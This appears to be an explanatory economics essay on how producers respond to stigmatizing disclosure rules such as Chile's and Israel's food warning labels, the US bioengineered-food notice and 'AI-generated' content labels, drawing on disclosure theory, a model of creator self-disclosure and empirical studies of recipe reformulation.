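# Do Stigmatizing Disclosure Mandates Change What Producers Do, or Only What They Reveal?

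## What is a stigmatizing disclosure mandate, and what can a producer do about one?

A stigmatizing disclosure mandate is a rule, set by a government or an online platform, that makes a producer reveal a fact likely to lower demand for the product. Most compulsory labels, such as net weight, don't have this effect. When the fact does put buyers off, the seller has a reason to do something other than simply print the label. "Stigmatizing" describes how buyers react and does not imply that they are wrong to do so.

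Since 2016, for example, Chile has required a front-of-pack warning, such as "High in sugar", on packaged foods whose sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories exceed a fixed concentration, called the threshold. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) found that sales of labelled breakfast cereals at Walmart's Chilean stores fell 26% relative to unlabelled ones. Israel has since adopted a similar policy.

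Since January 2022, packaged food manufacturers in the United States have had to tell shoppers when a product is "bioengineered", the legal term for what most people call genetically modified. The US Department of Agriculture's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), the notice issuing the rule, states that the disclosure conveys nothing about health, safety or the environment. Shoppers may still draw conclusions about these from a compulsory notice.

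The newest of these labels is "AI-generated". The European Union's AI Act has required it for some material since August 2026, and platforms have their own rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 study of platform policies, counts 13 platforms that promise to attach the label themselves, either where users break a disclosure rule or where users have no duty to disclose. The producer here is often one person with an account, since, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) points out, labelling schemes tend to put the duty on the uploader.

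*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. The AI label lowered both the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. This stigma depends on the audience. Altay and Gilardi cite a survey in which Americans felt negatively about people who post AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians felt positively. The same rule could therefore burden producers much more in one country than in another.

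### Labels about contents and labels about process

The sugar warning is about a product's contents, and any harm comes from eating the sugar. A process label tells the buyer how the producer made something, and the finished product may be the same as one made another way.

Messer, Costanigro and Kaiser (2017), in *Labeling Food Processes*, reviewed the research on process labels and warned that they can stigmatize conventionally produced food even where no evidence shows harm or any difference in composition. They would make a process label compulsory only where science has shown that the product damages human health. That demanding standard assumes that composition and safety are what buyers are entitled to know about, but people also care about wages, animals and land. UDaily's *Food labels can be mysterious*, the University of Delaware's account of the same research, gives fair-trade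 coffee as an example of a process label that helps buyers act on their values. Messer and colleagues welcome labels like that when they are voluntary. The dispute is over whether some buyers' preferences about how a product is made justify requiring every seller to disclose it.

The two kinds of label are harder to separate in law than in theory. The American rule concerns a process, genetic modification, but it depends on a food's contents, because a food counts as bioengineered only if modified genetic material is detectable in it. The same corn can therefore need the notice when sold as meal but not when sold as highly refined oil. USDA considered covering everything made from bioengineered crops but decided against it. A federal court will strike out the exclusion for undetectable material on 1 January 2028, according to Begley, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Court Sets January 1,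 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

AI labels also blur the line between process and contents. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) separates process-based labels, which explain how someone made an image, from harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead. It tested both on misleading AI-generated images, and even the plain "AI-generated" label made people believe the images' claims less. On a decorative pattern for a phone screen, that label describes only the process, since the method makes no difference to what the viewer gets. But it is close to a contents warning on a picture that purports to show a politician's arrest. The method is most of what the viewer needs to know there, because the picture's value depends on its having come from a camera.

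They are also imprecise. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) observe in *Understanding AI transparency* that a text lightly edited with AI tools differs greatly from one a language model wrote from a short prompt, yet a generic label leads readers to assume that AI did everything.

### One bakery, seven responses

A hypothetical bakery with annual receipts of $4 million supplies supermarkets with corn muffins in packs of six and runs a counter inside one of those supermarkets. The muffins contain 24 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and the country requires a warning above 20. The cornmeal comes from bioengineered corn, and the advertisement shows an AI-generated image of a muffin, so all three labels apply.

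The bakery can simply comply, printing the sugar warning and the bioengineered notice on the pack and labeling the advertisement "AI-generated." With this response, called plain disclosure, the bakery keeps whichever customers still want the muffins.

The producer can reformulate, which means changing the product or how it makes it so that the label no longer applies. It cuts the sugar to 19 grams and hires a photographer. Cutting the sugar may be harder. Barahona and colleagues explain that makers of yogurt or juice can swap sugar for cheap sweeteners, but in cereal and cookies sugar provides bulk, and substitutes may make the product crumble.

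Avoidance does not change the recipe. The bakery drops its sweetest muffin, stops selling in the country with the warning, or buys the same grade of cornmeal from a mill that handles only conventional corn. Switching suppliers is similar to reformulation, but it doesn't change the muffin.

Exemption-seeking means arranging, describing or lobbying over a product so that it falls within an exception to the disclosure duty. Under the American rule, according to USDA's *BE Frequently Asked Questions*, a single muffin from a bakery counter inside a grocery store is restaurant-type food and needs no notice, while a container of several muffins does. The bakery could therefore unpack its six-packs and sell the muffins singly at such a counter. It could also divide itself into two companies with receipts of $2 million each, since the rule exempts manufacturers below $2.5 million, though this works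 only if the regulator treats them as separate firms. Or it could launch a pork bun, which falls outside the rule if pork is the first ingredient listed, however much bioengineered corn follows. For its advertisement, the bakery might start from a real photograph, have software repaint most of it, and argue that the platform's allowance for minor editing covers the result.

Strategic ambiguity is disclosure that meets the rule but tells the reader little. The *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (eCFR, 2018) lets a manufacturer of this bakery's size print "Call for more food information" beside a telephone number. Callers hear the disclosure in a recorded message, and the word "bioengineered" appears nowhere on the pack.

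A producer can instead over-disclose, applying a label that may be untrue or unnecessary because that is cheaper than showing it does not apply. Suppose the muffins also contain cornstarch, and nobody at the bakery knows whether any modified genetic material survived the refining. Some commenters on the draft rule predicted that companies would use the notice to avoid the cost of testing. The final rule bars the notice on food that a company's records show is not bioengineered, but it permits the official symbol where the records are inconclusive. A bakery that never tests its starch may therefore lawfully print the symbol.

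The bakery can also conceal, which means staying silent when the duty to disclose covers it. An inspector can check by having a laboratory measure the sugar in a muffin. The picture is harder to check, and an article from MIT Sloan warns that few creators will willingly disclose. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a theoretical model of platform rules, uses two quantities to describe the creator's position. One is the probability that a detection program classifies a piece of content correctly, which is more than half but less than one. The other is the penalty for a creator whom the platform catches. Concealment becomes more tempting as either one falls.

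### Changing conduct and only revealing it

One way to sort these responses is by whether the bakery sells different products, or makes them differently, than it would have without the rule. If it does, the mandate changed the producer's conduct. Reformulation and avoidance both count as changes in conduct. Plain disclosure does not, because the muffin is unchanged and only the buyer's knowledge has grown. Ambiguous and excessive labels also leave the muffin unchanged, and buyers learn less from them than from plain disclosure. Concealment changes neither the product nor what anyone knows about it.

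Falling sales are hard to classify. If the warning halves demand for the muffins and the bakery bakes half as many, people eat less sugar, possibly a lot less. But the bakery still counts as only revealing information, because it was the customers who changed their behaviour.

Exemptions are harder to classify, because some producers are already exempt while others change their business to become exempt. Congress left restaurants out of the bioengineered rule, so a café that has always served corn muffins without a notice is doing what lawmakers expected. A $4 million manufacturer that splits in two to escape the notice is not, though it also sells its unlabelled muffins legally. A count of exempt products is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless someone also knows which products would have qualified before the rule.

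A change in conduct is not necessarily an improvement either. Less sugar in a muffin is probably good for the person eating it, and Barahona and colleagues found that Chilean producers who cut one nutrient usually improved several others too, with little sign of trade-offs. But if USDA is right that the notice conveys nothing about health, safety or the environment, a switch to conventional cornmeal may leave the buyer paying more for a muffin that is no better. UDaily reports an example from Messer in which a "low food miles" label can favour Canadian hothouse tomatoes over Florida tomatoes that probably took far less energy to grow and ship. Hiring the photographer is a closer call, because the new picture costs more than the generated one but shows the muffins that are for sale.

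### How researchers detect a response

Nobody can observe what the bakery would have done without the rule, so researchers have to estimate it. Most of the evidence on labels comes from two methods.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that a rule affects with the change over the same period in a group that it does not. Suppose average muffin sugar falls from 24 grams to 20 in the country with the warning, and from 24 to 23 next door, where there is no warning. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second:

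(20 − 24) − (23 − 24) = −3 grams

A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 4 grams to the rule, including the 1 gram that muffins would have lost anyway. The textbook example of using a comparison group is David Card and Alan Krueger's study, which compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, where the minimum wage rose in April 1992, with that in neighbouring Pennsylvania. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) briefly describes it.

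The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the rule. That check is useful, but as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) stresses, it cannot prove the assumption, because two groups can move together for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the rule.

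With labels, the rule can affect the comparison group too, because unlabelled products are often on the same shelf and a shopper who puts back a labelled cereal may well pick up an unlabelled one. Barahona and colleagues note that in the extreme case where every lost sale goes to a rival, a measured gap of 10% would mean that labelled products lost 5% and unlabelled ones gained 5%. Their 26% for cereal is also a gap between two groups of products, so the labelled cereals' own loss may have been smaller.

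Researchers can use bunching without a comparison group. They look for an unusual number of products just on the unlabelled side of a threshold. With no warning rule, a plot of all the muffins on the market by sugar content should be fairly smooth around 20 grams. If bakers are reformulating to escape the warning, the plot will show more muffins than expected just under 20 grams and fewer just above. To measure the excess, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the parts of the plot well away from the threshold, extends it across the threshold, and counts the products above the curve. Economists first used the technique to study taxes, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes its spread to regulation and other fields. A guide on the World Bank's Development Impact blog repeats the criticism that the estimate depends on the curve.

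The pattern is easy to see in Chilean juice. In 2016 more than half of the juices exceeded the first sugar threshold, and by 2018 most were below it. But products can also cluster at a threshold without being reformulated. Many Chilean milk products were already at the strictest threshold before the law took effect, because legislators had set it at 5 grams per 100 millilitres, which happens to be the natural sugar content of whole milk. A plot from a single year would have made this clustering look like strategic reformulation.

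Bunching also requires a measurable quantity. Sugar is measured in grams, but "AI-generated" has no agreed unit, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* discusses the missing threshold in EU law. Unless a rule-maker sets a measurable threshold, such as a share of the pixels, producers have nowhere to bunch, and researchers have to look for changed conduct some other way.

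## What does economic theory predict producers will do?

The best-known result in the economics of disclosure suggests that mandates are often pointless. If buyers are suspicious enough, sellers will voluntarily reveal nearly everything about their products, a process economists call unraveling.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

In an invented example, five bakeries sell muffins containing 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Shoppers can't tell how much sugar the muffins contain unless the pack shows it. They will pay $6 for a pack, minus 10 cents for every gram of sugar they expect per 100 grams. Each bakery can print its true figure at no cost or leave it off, but it can't legally print a false one.

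If every pack of muffins is blank, shoppers expect the average, 20 grams, and pay $4 for any pack. The 10-gram bakery could charge $5 by printing its figure, and the 15-gram bakery could charge $4.50, so both print. Shoppers now expect 25 grams in a blank pack and will pay only $3.50 for it. The 20-gram bakery then prints too, because it can charge $4 if shoppers see its figure. The two bakeries that still leave their packs blank average 27.5 grams and get $3.25 a pack, so the 25-gram bakery prints and charges $3.50. The 30-gram bakery has no reason to print, but shoppers can infer its figure because no other bakery would leave a pack blank.

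Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a monopolist is under the same pressure to disclose as competing sellers. In his example, a seller offers closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but can be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that an unmarked box is empty. The buyer can work this out without any experience of the seller, by understanding what the seller wants.

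Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a game between a buyer and a salesman. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product and may withhold any of them, but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the buyer shows "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is bad news. The salesman can then do no better than to disclose everything.

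If real shoppers reasoned this way, they would already assume that an unlabelled cereal was full of sugar, and a stigmatizing disclosure mandate would have no effect on sales. Grossman accepted this implication where disclosure is free, and concluded that a law against lying is enough. But he noted that the theorem fails when disclosure costs money, and told readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

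*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, describes a test of the theory in which Alan Mathios studied salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, many makers of higher-fat dressings did not disclose fat content, although they could have done so credibly and at little cost. Fat content varied widely among the dressings without a fat figure, so buyers could not identify the fattest ones by the missing figure. Once the law required the figure, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, so buyers had evidently not been assuming the worst about dressings that lacked one.

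### Why sellers stay silent anyway

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling, and the failure of any one of them can stop it.

One assumption is that disclosure is free. Suppose the bakeries must pay a laboratory 30 cents a pack before they can print a figure. The 20-gram bakery still prints, because it keeps $3.70 after the fee and would get only $3.50 for a blank pack. The 25-gram bakery would gain 25 cents by printing and spend 30, so it leaves its packs blank, as does the 30-gram bakery. In general, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. He also showed that a mandate is wasteful when cost is the only obstacle to disclosure. In the example, it would shift 25 cents a pack from the 30-gram bakery to the 25-gram one and cost each of them 30 cents.

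Producers sometimes withhold quality information for reasons other than the cost of disclosing it. Dranove and Jin report that only about half of American health maintenance organizations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality scores through the industry's main accrediting body. Some of the others had supplied their data but told the accreditor not to publish it under their names.

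Another assumption is that buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom says his buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." This is plausible for sugar, since every muffin has a sugar content and a blank pack plainly omits it. But someone looking at a picture online doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. An honest photographer who wants to stand out also has to prove a negative, that no AI was involved. Grossman's remedy for claims that nobody can verify is a warranty. A carmaker that cannot prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down. A picture has no similar failure that would trigger payment, so a warranty against AI use would work only if someone detected the AI.

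Buyers must also be sceptical, and many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender knew something and chose whether to tell a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on the accuracy of their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect to benefit from withholding. Supermarket shoppers rarely get such feedback, since they are seldom told how much sugar an unlabelled cereal contained.

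Finally, unraveling needs buyers who agree about which products are worse. In the muffin example everyone dislikes sugar, but attitudes to AI-generated posts differ by country, according to the survey that Altay and Gilardi cite. Where half the audience likes AI, there is no type that everyone considers worst, so silence can't signal it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers a newer theory of why some sellers volunteer bad news. Each firm knows how much disclosure would hurt or help it but others don't, and their uncertainty alone can lead firms to systematically disclose unfavourable facts. If so, a creator who volunteers "made with AI" does not necessarily think the stigma is small.

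A mandate is meant for sellers who would otherwise stay silent. Grossman accepts one other use for it, when buyers would not know what to ask. A house, for example, can have so many possible defects that it is easier to require the seller to list the ones he knows of than to have the buyer ask about each. Dranove and Jin report that many theoretical papers find mandates can help consumers, often at the expense of profits.

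When disclosure shifts sales toward better products, sellers earn more from quality and should improve it, and some do. After Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998, hospitalizations for food-borne illness fell by 20%, mostly because restaurants and home cooks became cleaner, not because diners switched restaurants. Other sellers raise their published scores without improving quality. American nursing homes that had to publish some quality measures showed no significant improvement on those and got worse on the unpublished ones. Hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania had a reason to turn away the sickest heart surgery patients because their death rates were published.

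### Choosing the cheapest response

A simple cost comparison can predict which of these a producer will do. Four quantities matter:

- s is the profit the producer loses on sales if it applies the label.
- c is the cost of reformulating, including any loss from selling a product that customers like less.
- e is the cost of qualifying for an exemption.
- p × F is the expected cost of concealment, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

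The producer picks the response with the lowest cost:

min(s, c, e, p × F)

If unraveling worked perfectly, buyers would already assume what the label tells them, so s would be zero and every producer would simply print the label. In practice s can be large. Wang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, estimates that compulsory AI disclosure on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter caused projects involving AI to raise 39.8% less money.

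The table applies the comparison to three producers, using invented figures in thousands of dollars a year. The juice maker faces a sugar warning rule that exempts powders customers mix at home. The advertising agency and the illustrator face an AI label that does not apply to minor edits of human work.

| Producer | Label (s) | Reformulate (c) | Exemption (e) | Conceal (p × F) | Cheapest response |
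|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice maker | 100 | 30 | 60 | 0.7 × 200 = 140 | Reformulate |
| Advertising agency | 40 | 70 | 24 | 0.4 × 150 = 60 | Seek exemption |
| Illustrator | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | Conceal |

Suppose enforcement improves and the chance of detection rises by 0.2 for all three. The juice maker and the agency did not intend to conceal anything, so their behavior does not change. The illustrator's expected penalty rises from 2 to 6, which exceeds the label's cost of 5, so the illustrator starts to disclose.

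Suppose instead that detection stays where it was and lawmakers widen the exemptions, so that qualifying costs a quarter as much. The agency saves money. The juice maker can qualify at a cost of 15, half the cost of reformulating, so it sells powder and leaves the sugar in. The illustrator can qualify at a cost of 1.5, which is less than the expected penalty of 2, so the illustrator qualifies and obeys the law without labelling anything.

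If both changes happen together, better detection achieves little. The illustrator no longer switches from concealment to disclosure, because an exemption costs 1.5 and a label costs 5. By this reasoning, stricter enforcement produces honest labels only from producers who have no cheap exemption available.

The comparison also suggests that large firms should reformulate more readily than small ones, because lost sales grow with the size of the business while the cost of developing a new recipe is mostly the same regardless of firm size. Products just over a threshold need the smallest change, which is why foods bunch just below thresholds. Concealment should be most common where p is close to zero, as it is for research papers written with AI help.

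The analysis so far assumes that producers don't care about honesty, though some do. It also treats s as fixed, although s depends on what rivals do. A warning makes a cereal conspicuous if it is the only one in twenty that carries it, but probably not if nineteen do.

### When a label is cheaper than proof

A producer that the rule does not cover may still have to prove that it isn't covered. Call the cost of this proof t. Suppose the bakery with the untested cornstarch could test every batch for $12,000 a year. If it neither tests nor labels the starch, it might face a one-in-ten chance of a complaint that costs $100,000 to settle, an expected cost of $10,000. If printing the bioengineered symbol would reduce its profit by only $4,000, it will print the symbol whether or not any modified genetic material survives in the starch.

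So theory predicts over-disclosure where the stigma is mild, proof is expensive and accusations are likely. Over-disclosure can reinforce itself, because buyers learn less from each label as unnecessary labels become more common. That lowers the stigma, s, and gives the next producer even less reason to pay for proof. Some American bakeries went further and added sesame to their bread, which made the allergen label true.

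Grossman warned in 1981 that disclosures could become so noisy that they no longer revealed the seller's quality. His example was American securities law, which requires a company issuing new stock to disclose every material fact. If the investment goes badly, buyers can sue over whatever the company left out, so the company discloses an enormous amount in advance, much of it irrelevant, and buyers have to pay to interpret it.

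A duty to disclose can also discourage producers from learning about their own products. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite argued in 1985 that if a drug company must publish everything it learns about side effects, it may run fewer studies of them. A bakery that must disclose what its records show about its starch has the same reason to keep less detailed records.

### A model of creators and AI

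The comparison above takes the audience's reaction and the penalty as given. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, by Juan Wu, Zhe Zhang and Amit Mehra, lets both vary. In its model, each creator on a platform such as YouTube makes one piece of content and decides whether to use AI. The platform takes a share r of the revenue. It can rely only on its own detection program to find and label AI content, or it can also require creators to label their own AI content and penalize those it catches hiding it.

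Human-made content has a quality of 1 and costs h to make. AI content has quality v, which may be higher or lower than 1, and costs only a fraction δ of h. Audiences differ in how well they receive AI. A number f between 0 and 1, spread evenly across creators, gives the share of a work's value that survives an AI label. At f = 1 the audience doesn't mind, and at f = 0 the label makes the work worthless. If the platform exposes a creator who hid the AI, the audience marks the work down again, by a factor k. With p as the chance of detection and F as the penalty, the creator's payoffs under a self-disclosure rule are:

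- No AI: (1 − r) − h
- AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δ × h
- AI, concealed: (1 − r) × [p × (f × k × v − F) + (1 − p) × v] − δ × h

Under detection alone, producers face no penalty for not disclosing and no extra loss of trust, so the payoff from using AI is the last formula with F = 0 and k = 1.

The main result is that creators' choices depend on f. Creators with hostile audiences avoid AI, those with receptive audiences use it and say so, and those in between use it and hide it. A creator with a hostile audience does not gain from concealment, because exposure would destroy most of the work's value. A creator with a receptive audience has little to gain from it, because that audience barely punishes the label. The simple cost comparison, with the same p and F for everyone, predicts concealment wherever the stigma is greatest and an honest alternative is expensive. In this model, the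 greatest stigma can instead make creators give up AI.

The size of each group depends on how good AI is. Wu, Zhang and Mehra draw their diagrams for a detection accuracy of 0.6, a platform share of 30%, h = 0.5 and k = 0.8. If AI also cuts production costs by a fifth and its content is as good as human content, their formulas imply that 24% of creators use AI under detection alone. The detection program misses four in ten of them, so about 10% of everything on the platform is unlabeled AI content. Under a self-disclosure rule, 14% of creators use AI and all of them admit it, even with no penalty. The rule leads the other 10% of creators to go back to making content by hand.

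If AI content is 50% better than human content, 71% of creators use AI under detection alone. With a self-disclosure rule and the penalty that earns the platform the most, 46% avoid AI, 21% use it secretly, and 33% use it and disclose it. A penalty about twice as high would end the concealment, but the platform would not want it because more creators would give up AI, and the platform earns its commission on AI content whether or not creators disclose it.

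The platform gains from a self-disclosure rule only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. With the figures above, that means AI content between about 0.86 and 1.14 times as good as human content. Below that range nobody uses AI, so the rule has no effect. Above it, the rule discourages creators from using a better technology and attaches an unpopular label to good work. As quality rises further, the platform's preferred penalty falls, eventually to zero.

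The rule always reduces both the amount of unlabelled AI content and creators' total profit. It also lowers the average quality of content whenever AI is better than human work and the rule still deters some creators from using it. These predictions assume a platform that maximizes its commission. A government that wants viewers to know whether content is AI-made might well choose the penalty that the platform rejects.

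Some of the model's simplifications favour concealment. Unlike Milgrom's sceptical buyers, viewers infer nothing from a missing label and give unlabelled content its full value. If they grew suspicious, creators would gain less from hiding AI use, but also from honest work by hand. Other simplifications rule out some responses entirely. Creators can appeal a wrong flag at no cost, so none over-disclose to be safe. AI use is all or nothing, so creators cannot use a little of it or word the label vaguely.

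The model also has no legal exemptions, but adding one to the example in which AI is 50% better shows roughly what an exemption would do. Suppose a creator can spend 0.3 per piece to bring AI content within the exemption, compared with 0.5 to make the piece by hand, and that viewers give the unlabelled result its full value. Using the exemption then pays 0.35. Working by hand pays 0.20 and concealment pays at most 0.31, so creators would stop doing either if the penalty stayed the same. Some creators who used to disclose would also switch, leaving 71% exempt and 29% disclosing. The platform would have no violations left to punish and no human-made content. If qualifying cost 0.5 per piece, no creator would use the exemption.

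## Do producers change the product to escape a warning label?

Many food producers change their recipes to escape a warning label, provided the change is small and shoppers would otherwise avoid the product. Researchers can check this most directly with food because package labels list sugar and salt content. They can compare photographs of supermarket shelves from before and after a law takes effect to see which recipes changed and by how much.

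### Chile's limits

Chile's law requires a black octagon on the front of a pack for each limit the product exceeds, so one product can carry up to four. The government announced the details in June 2015, a year before the first labels became compulsory, and tightened the limits in June 2018 and June 2019. The table gives the first and last limits, per 100 grams or 100 millilitres, from Kanter, Reyes and colleagues (2018), *The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law*.

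| | Solids, 2016 | Solids, 2019 | Liquids, 2016 | Liquids, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugars | 22.5 g | 10 g | 6 g | 5 g |
| Calories | 350 kcal | 275 kcal | 100 kcal | 70 kcal |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 400 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 4 g | 3 g | 3 g |

A solid yogurt and a chocolate bar face the same limits. The law doesn't cover food with no added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup, so plain oats carry no label even though they exceed 350 kilocalories. Small producers had three extra years to comply, and micro-enterprises were exempt until June 2026, according to *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues, 2025).

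Companies also may not advertise a labelled product to children under 14, and nobody may sell or promote it in schools. A manufacturer that gets its product below the limits avoids both the octagon and these restrictions, so it is hard to tell which of them prompted the change.

### What cereal makers did

Breakfast cereal is the most closely studied category, partly because some cereals exceed the limits and carry labels while others don't. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) combines the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile with nutrition tables for 94 cereals from before and after the law.

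In 2016, 55 of the cereals exceeded the calorie limit. By 2018, manufacturers had brought 13 of them under it, and eight of those were right at 350 kilocalories. Of the 27 cereals that started above 22.5 grams of sugar, nine dropped below that level, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Weighted by sales, average sugar content fell by 11.5% and average calorie content by 2.8%.

The cereals that bunched at the sugar limit had still lost a lot of sugar, an average of 8.2 grams per 100 grams. Barahona and colleagues estimate that reformulating raised the cost of making a cereal by 2.8 cents per 100 grams, or 4.4% of the average price. Most cereals above a limit stayed above it, presumably because meeting it would have cost more than that or spoiled the taste.

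Alé-Chilet and Moshary (2022), in *Beyond Consumer Switching*, found the same bunching in different data, including monthly sales figures and nutrition tables collected in two stores. They found that the share of the cereal market under the calorie cutoff grew from about 13% to 28%, according to *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*, an article on the study from Moshary's business school, Chicago Booth.

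Producers' choice of cereals to reformulate fits the cost comparison from the theory. Cereals were more likely to end up under the limit if they started close to it, or if shoppers had believed they were healthy, in which case a label would reduce their sales the most. To measure beliefs, Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no warning labels at the time, to guess the contents of each cereal. They guessed sugar fairly well and calories badly. In Chile, sales of labelled cereals that people had thought were low in calories fell by about 40% relative to unlabelled ones and stayed down. Sales of labelled cereals already known to be high in calories fell somewhat at first but recovered within about six months.

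### How much of the gain came from firms

The 2023 study also estimates what the labels were worth to shoppers. In its model, people choose cereals by taste, price and what they believe about the contents, but the true contents determine the health effects. The study compares a simulated market without labels with three that have them, each giving manufacturers more freedom to react than the one before.

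- With prices and recipes frozen, labels made the average shopper better off by $0.27 a year, or 1.1% of cereal spending.
- When firms could also change their prices, the gain fell to $0.25, because unlabelled cereals became more expensive.
- When firms could change their recipes too, the gain rose to $0.46, or 1.8% of spending.

Firms' responses therefore account for about two-fifths of the total gain, all of it from recipe changes. Alé-Chilet and Moshary instead measured the calorie content of the cereal people bought, which fell by about 4%. They attributed more than half of that fall to recipe changes in cereals that people kept buying.

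A gain of 46 cents a year is small, though cereal is only one food. It is 8% of what shoppers would gain in the model if they knew exactly what every cereal contained. The figure depends on the strong assumptions that manufacturers keep the taste exactly the same when they reformulate and that shoppers never suspect an unlabelled cereal might be just under the limit.

The second assumption matters because, once firms reformulate in the simulation, more cereals go without a label and the average unlabelled cereal contains more sugar than before. Shoppers who take a missing label as a good sign are then misled slightly more, and in the model a loss on sugar partly offsets a large gain on calories. Counting reformulated products would not capture this drawback of bunching.

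In the same model, the best sugar limit would be 16.5 grams if recipes never changed, because it would give shoppers the most information. Since firms do change their recipes, the best limit is 8.5 grams, which pushes them to cut more sugar and gives shoppers 20% more benefit than the 16.5-gram limit would. Chile's final limit of 10 grams is close to the 8.5-gram optimum.

### The rest of the supermarket

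A single category might be unusual, so in 2025 Barahona and colleagues extended the work to all the food that regular customers bought at Walmart. After the law, sugar fell 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams per dollar spent, and calories fell 6%, from 488 to 457. These before-and-after figures have no unaffected comparison group, but the fall was sharp and came as the labels appeared.

The improvement came from people choosing a different product of the same kind, and from manufacturers changing the products. Customers did not switch from cereal to fruit. Cereal made up 9.9% of spending on breakfast foods both before and after the law.

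Manufacturers changed some foods much more than others. Nearly all the yogurts that had been over the sugar limit dropped below it, but fewer than one in ten cookies did. Coca-Cola took enough sugar out of regular Fanta and Sprite to remove their labels in September 2017. Manufacturers kept the recipes of some other soft drinks, probably because a sugar-free version was already on sale.

The best-known figure from Chile is Rebolledo and colleagues' finding that the share of products needing a warning fell from 71% to 53%. They photographed packaged food in Santiago supermarkets between 2015 and 2020 and analyzed only the best-selling products. Their percentages apply the strict 2019 limits to every year, so they do not show how many products carried a label at the time. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, an earlier study by the same group, found that the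 share fell from 51% to 44% in the first phase under the looser limits that applied then.

The share of drinks and other liquids over at least one limit fell the most, from 52% to 26%. The share of solid foods over at least one limit fell from 81% to 67%, but the share over the calorie limit did not fall. Manufacturers followed the rules closely with yogurt. A third of yogurts exceeded the final sugar limit before the law, 28% after the first phase, 23% after the second and none after the third. Three-quarters of yogurts had at most 13.1 grams of sugar before the law, and by 2020 three-quarters had at most 9.9 grams, a tenth of a gram under the limit. Candy and sweet baked goods barely changed, and 98% of sweet baked goods were still over at least one limit in 2020.

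This study has no comparison group either, and it samples whatever was on the shelves each year, so a discontinued product counts the same as an improved one. Rebolledo offers a reason to credit the law, saying in the Global Food Research Program's *Nutrient warning labels yield healthier food supply for Chile* that packaged food had seen almost no significant nutritional improvement before it. The stepwise pattern in yogurt is better evidence, since a general shift towards healthier eating would probably not have coincided with each new limit.

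### Israel: a comparison group and no advertising ban

Israel introduced its warning labels in January 2020 and tightened the limits a year later. The sugar limit went from 13.5 to 10 grams per 100 grams, sodium from 500 to 400 milligrams and saturated fat from 5 to 4 grams. Israel borrowed from Chile's design but put no restrictions on advertising.

For *Strategic Adaptation to Future Demand Shifts*, Avishay-Rizi and Reshef (2025) had research assistants photograph packs in 39 food categories at supermarkets every month or two from mid-2017 to 2021. They found that Israel's warning-label law barely affected foreign producers, for whom Israel is a tiny market. In their ketchup example, Israel accounts for 85% of the local company Osem's ketchup sales but less than 0.5% of Heinz's. Osem introduced a low-sodium version before the labels arrived, while Heinz said it would keep its international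 recipe.

The same gap appears across the supermarket. Producers reformulated 137 of the 1,007 Israeli products that were about to need a label, or 14%, to get below at least one limit. Foreign producers did so for 7 of 554 products, about 1%. Nearly all the reformulated Israeli products had been just above a limit, and they tended to end up just below it. Israeli firms were no more likely than foreign ones to make recipe changes that would have left the label in place. A general taste for healthier food does not easily explain this pattern, because it would also have led firms to improve products far above the limits.

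Labels reduced sales, which gave firms a reason to change their recipes. Labelled products sold 16% less than unlabelled ones after the labels appeared. A sugar label cut sales by about 25% and a sodium label by about 11%, while a saturated fat label made no clear difference. The sugar label reduced sales of yogurts and salads but not of cookies, ice cream or chocolate. Before any shopper had seen a label, firms had concentrated their recipe changes in the categories where labels later reduced sales, so they must have predicted the reaction fairly well.

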